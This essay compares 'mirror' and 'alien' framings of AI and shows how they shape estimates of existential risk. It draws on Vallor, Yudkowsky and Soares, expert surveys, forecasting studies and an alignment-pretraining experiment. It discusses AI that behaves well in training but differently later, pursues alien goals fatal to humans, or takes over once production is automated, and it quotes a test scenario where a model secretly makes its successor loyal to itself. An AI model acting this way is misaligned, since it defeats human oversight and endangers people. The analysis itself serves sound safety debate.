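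### Vallor's mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who used to work on AI ethics at Google, fears that people will surrender their practical wisdom to machines. Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) compares AI to a mirror. In Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024), an interview about the book, she says people know there is no second face behind the bathroom mirror, only a reflection that looks like a face but has none of its warmth or depth. She thinks a language model's output is related to human thought in the same way. The model learns from what people have written, so its answers show human intelligence and taste, but in her view nobody is behind them.

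Her main reason is that thinking requires experience, which a language model lacks. It has instead a statistical map of how words and ideas go together. She also says that if a user asks a model how it reached an answer, it makes up a plausible explanation that soon fails under further questions.

Hinton disagrees. He thinks these models understand language in much the same way as people do, and that humanity may be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Vallor replies that brains and language models are only superficially alike. Her interviewer mentioned a middle position from the scientists Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who suggest that AI systems might have minds of an unfamiliar kind. Vallor doubts that present systems have minds but accepts that people might build a machine mind one day.

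She thinks the main danger comes from people. A review in the magazine Comment quotes her warning of "moral deskilling", in which people who let AI do their moral and political reasoning get too little practice at it. She also worries that they will lose confidence in their own judgement if they keep hearing that machines are better. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she treats talk of "superhuman" AI as part of a dangerous ideology, whether the speaker promises triumph or predicts doom.

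Vallor expects AI to be useful in medicine, energy and farming, and doesn't want to stop it. But according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she compares relying on it in an unprecedented crisis to climbing an unfamiliar mountain while looking in a mirror that points backwards. If she is right, AI might be less able to destroy humanity than some people fear, but also less able to protect it, since stopping a new kind of weapon may take ideas that nobody has written down.

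The argument about experience is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, as are Vervaeke's doubts about whether a machine can care about anything. Vallor herself calls language models "mindless toasters" that do a lot of cognitive work.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's alien

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Vallor that a machine can talk like a person without having a mind like a person's, but they find this frightening. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted by the website Prometheus Root, they predict systems that will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" but won't hate people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems use the world's resources for their own ends, people will tend to die as a side effect.

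Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Nobody can read those numbers as a list of goals. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares describes AI as grown rather than built. Developers can see how the system behaves during training, but several different goals could produce the same behaviour.

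Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants. People ended up wanting things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex, rather than having many descendants as their goal. Once they invented contraception, they could have sex without having children. Similarly, an AI might behave well in training because good behaviour happens to get it what it wants there, and then behave very differently when it has more options.

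Predicting human writing need not give a system human motives. A detective can become good at predicting a murderer's next move without wanting to kill anyone. In a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that learning from human writing does not limit a system to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. A system given only the product must work out the primes to predict what comes next, which can be practically impossible.

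Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company builds AI to automate jobs, complain that the book offers little evidence for such a strong claim. The comparison with evolution also has an obvious weakness, because developers can test a model in new situations and retrain it when it does something they dislike, whereas evolution could not foresee contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can correct only the behaviour they see.

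### How a framing enters an estimate

As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, each estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on one person's guesses about several things, such as how hard alignment is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies four probabilities together, but three are enough to show the effect of a framing:

P = C × A × F.

C is the probability that someone builds an AI capable of killing everyone. A is the probability that such an AI has aims that conflict with human survival, and F is the probability that people then fail to stop it. The result leaves out the risk from people who deliberately use AI to kill, which has to be added separately.

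Suppose two researchers agree that C is 80% and F is 50%. The first thinks of AI as a mirror and puts A at 5%, which gives a risk of 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2%. The second thinks of it as an alien and puts A at 80%, which gives 32%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 16 even though they agree about how capable AI will become and how well people could control a hostile system.

In this example, the risk would be only 40% even if the AI were certain to have deadly aims, because C and F limit the total. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what happens if someone builds superhuman AI, so they can set C at 100%. But to be 95% sure that everyone would die, they would need A and F to be about 97% each. The alien framing supports a high A, but they need separate arguments to show that people could not stop the machine.

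Experts seem to divide along similar lines. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. *The Economics of p(doom)* associates the tool view with low estimates of catastrophe and the agent view with high ones. This association doesn't show that experts' views of AI determine their estimates. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may be more likely to describe it as an agent. Many of the experts Field surveyed also did not know specific ideas from safety research, which could affect both their view of AI and their estimate.

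### What a mirror might reflect

The mirror framing doesn't always lead to a low risk estimate, because people can draw different conclusions from it. The table uses illustrative numbers. It starts with C at 80%, A at 25% and F at 50%, which give a risk of 10%, and changes one factor at a time.

| Conclusion from the mirror framing | Change | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no aims of its own | A falls to 5% | 2% |
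| AI picks up ordinary human values | A falls to 15% | 6% |
| AI picks up human aggression | A rises to 40% | 16% |
| People trust AI too much to oversee it properly | F rises to 80% | 16% |
| AI cannot go far beyond the people it learned from | C falls to 20% | 2.5% |

Vallor's view is closest to the first row, but a system might not need experience to have something that works like an aim. A chess program feels nothing about winning, but it will get around almost any obstacle its opponent creates. If companies build systems that pursue larger tasks in the same way, lacking a mind won't make those systems safe.

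The second and third rows depend on which part of humanity the system reflects. Very few people want to kill everyone, and human writing contains much moral advice, but it also contains the speeches of conquerors and the plans of murderers. Even ordinary human values may not be reassuring in a machine much more powerful than people, because people with ordinary values have driven many weaker species to extinction, often without intending to.

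Vallor's own fear belongs in the fourth row, since people who have stopped practising their judgement would be worse at noticing a dangerous system. Combining that row with the first gives a risk of 3.2%, which is still low because the AI rarely has dangerous aims. But weak oversight would also help a terrorist or a dictator misuse AI, and the formula leaves that out.

The claim in the last row is already hard to defend for some tasks. AI systems have persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and won a forecasting tournament against hundreds of entrants, so systems that learn from human writing can at least match the best humans at some things. They may still be unable to produce some kinds of new idea.

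### Each side accuses the other of anthropomorphism

Each side of the debate thinks the other is anthropomorphizing, or mistakenly attributing human traits to something that doesn't have them. A 2017 dispute shows why. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had written that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human nature and computers. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that people who feared a robot takeover were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker argued that being clever is different from wanting power.

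Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that Shermer, rather than safety researchers, was treating AI as human. Safety researchers constantly warn against doing so, and many of them worry because an AI's mind might be too different from ours to predict. Shermer had assumed that a dangerous machine would need human emotions such as vengefulness. But builders who destroy ant colonies when they put up houses don't hate ants, and a bulldozer with its throttle jammed open will wreck a city without feeling anything.

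Shermer had also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost's claim that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres answered with Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which pursues its target without feelings. The example does not show that a superhuman AI would have a target that endangers people. To support that claim, Torres argues that human values are so complicated that developers may leave something out, and that getting them 90% right may be no better than dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number.

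That comparison may be too pessimistic. A phone number with one wrong digit usually reaches a stranger, but a small mistake in someone's values often does little harm. Most people can live peacefully beside neighbours whose values differ somewhat from their own. Torres would presumably reply that neighbours have roughly equal power, and that the same difference would matter much more between people and a superhuman AI.

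*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, disputes a different comparison. People who fear AI often point out that more intelligent species have wiped out less intelligent ones, but the essay argues that intelligence did not decide those cases. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Richards and his colleagues think that the idea of species fighting for dominance may come from our history as primates, and that evolution usually favours cooperation between species.

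They also note that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and protect us, much as we have reason to protect the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without people only after companies had automated mines, power plants, factories and shipping, and each step would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

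This part of the essay has its own problem with anthropomorphism, because an AI would protect the people who maintain it only if it wanted to keep running or needed to for some other goal. Sceptics such as Pinker say machines need not have such drives. If an AI had no interest in its own survival, its dependence on people would not protect them, just as a missile's dependence on its engine does not stop it from blowing itself up.

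The argument about intervention is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI's goals. It lowers F, at least while people still run the economy. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might decide to kill us if production were fully automated. But each step towards full automation would probably be profitable, so people might notice the danger and keep automating anyway.

Neither accusation settles how large A should be. If we stop assuming that AI is like a person, we can't cite human ambition as a reason to think it dangerous, or human kindness and common sense as reasons to think it safe, so we are left mostly uncertain. People who argue for a high A usually say that almost any large goal would use up land, energy or materials that humans need. That argument doesn't require AI to resemble a person, but it assumes AI would pursue its goals on a very large scale, and people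 disagree about whether it would.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of such disagreements in almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews AI researchers, executives and many others, often for two or three hours. Two AI models independently summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. A third model combined their results.

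The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones, even if the guests had never met, and judged that 7,526 of 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions. For each of these pairs, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

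| Type of root disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can good AI systems stop a dangerous one? | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will superhuman AI arrive gradually? | 25.7% |
| Fact | Have people always found defences against new technologies? | 19.0% |
| Value | How bad would a particular outcome be? | 11.1% |

Most of the small remainder concerned definitions. Forecasts made up about 11% of the premises in these arguments but caused more than twice as many disagreements as that share would suggest. Facts caused about half as many as their share would suggest.

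For example, the study compared Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. Both men thought human extinction would be terrible. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add protections as they did with jet engines, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between them, four of which depended on whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up.

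Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to think of AI as something people design, whose behaviour its makers can foresee and control. Five guests argued that evolution gave people a drive to dominate, and that AI would lack it because engineers don't need to build it in. Pessimists tend to think that AI's abilities and goals emerge during training without anyone planning them. Twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and four that its mind could be too alien for people to understand. Eight others, closer to Vallor, said that AI is a tool and that the danger comes from the people who use it.

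Only five guests argued that AI would lower total extinction risk, saying it was more likely to save humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens than to destroy it. Four argued that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died, but this would not prevent human extinction. Most of the optimistic arguments were reasons to think AI itself is less dangerous, but a harmless AI might do nothing about the other dangers.

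These figures come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and the questions, so they can't show how common each view is among experts. They also depend on the judgement of AI models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but the models had written the summaries themselves. The check did not cover the later step of sorting the disagreements into types.

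The low share for values may also make the wider debate look simpler than it is, because the models compared opinions about the danger itself, where values matter less. Two people could agree that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to build it, as the dispute over Bostrom's early launch dates showed.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute study in which eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters argued directly, to find out why they disagreed. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking to one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by the funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement.

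The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end among sceptics, and fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants. Many of those who changed their estimates said the discussions were not the reason. Of the six worried participants who lowered theirs, three did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

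The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main disagreements, which fit the three factors closely:

- How long it will take for AI to go far beyond human ability (C).
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction (A).
- Whether it would still be hard for an advanced AI to kill every human (F).
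- How well society will respond (F).

Only the second factor, A, is directly about whether AI is more like a mirror or an alien. If A alone explained the whole gap, with C at 80% and F at 50%, the sceptics would have to put A at 0.25% and the worried group at about 63%. But moderate disagreements about all three factors produce the same gap. Someone who puts each factor at 10% gets a total risk of 0.1%, and someone who puts each at 63% gets 25%. So people can give very different estimates without having completely different views of what AI is.

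The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents, the comparison Richards and his colleagues reject.

The institute looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. One of the best candidates was an outside evaluator's finding on whether AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points. This is less hopeful than the podcast study's suggestion that new evidence could settle many disagreements about causes and forecasts. Evidence about today's systems may not persuade people who disagree about what far more powerful ones would do.

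The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. One commenter on the study, who otherwise shared the worried group's views, thought extinction alone might be only a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

Both studies conclude that people disagree mainly about how AI will develop and behave, and less about moral values. The studies used very different methods, which makes their shared conclusion somewhat more credible, although one had only 22 participants and the other relied on recorded interviews.

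### Do stories about AI change how AI behaves?

If AI systems reflect human writing, they may also reflect what people write about AI. A model that has read thousands of stories about machines turning against their makers might learn that this is how AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing four versions of a small language model. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most of the writing about AI removed. The other two learned from text that included invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

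The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with a good and a bad choice. In one, the model was designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to itself instead of its developers. The researchers based about a third of the situations on material that the invented documents did not cover, to check whether the models had learned anything more general.

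| Text used in training | Bad choices on topics in the invented documents | Bad choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and they also helped on new topics. The bad examples had a small effect that did not spread to other topics. The researchers then gave all the models the same further training in helpfulness and safety, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The extra documents lowered scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

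Surprisingly, after the further training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to correct if it has already learned what bad behaviour looks like. But when they added these stories only near the end of the original training, some of the harm lasted. The study therefore gives people little reason to stop writing about the dangers of AI, and companies a much better reason to add examples of AI behaving well.

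The experiment supports the mirror framing's claim that models pick up patterns from human writing, and it suggests that A depends partly on the text developers train them on. But it doesn't show whether the good behaviour was more than an imitation. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the model had learned to predict what a well-behaved AI character would choose, without acquiring that character's motives. The models were also far smaller than leading systems and only chose between two written answers. Tice and colleagues could not afford to train several copies of each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

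### Do descriptions of AI change people's estimates?

What people read about AI can also affect how much they worry about it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines about the catastrophe AI might cause, the harm it already does, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms.

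This is evidence against the Noema essay's claim that talk of extinction would distract people from problems such as surveillance and manipulation. But the experiment measured only the public's concern. Governments and researchers have limited time and money, so they might still neglect one danger while working on another.

The headlines also presented different dangers and benefits, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to different descriptions of the same system. To test the framings directly, researchers could tell half of the participants that an AI is a reflection of human writing and tell the other half that the same AI is an alien mind that has learned to imitate people, then ask everyone for C, A and F separately. If the mirror group gave a lower A, that would be the effect the framing is supposed to have. If they also gave a lower F, the comparison might be making them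 overconfident, because people who think of an AI as a mirror may see less need for a plan to control it.
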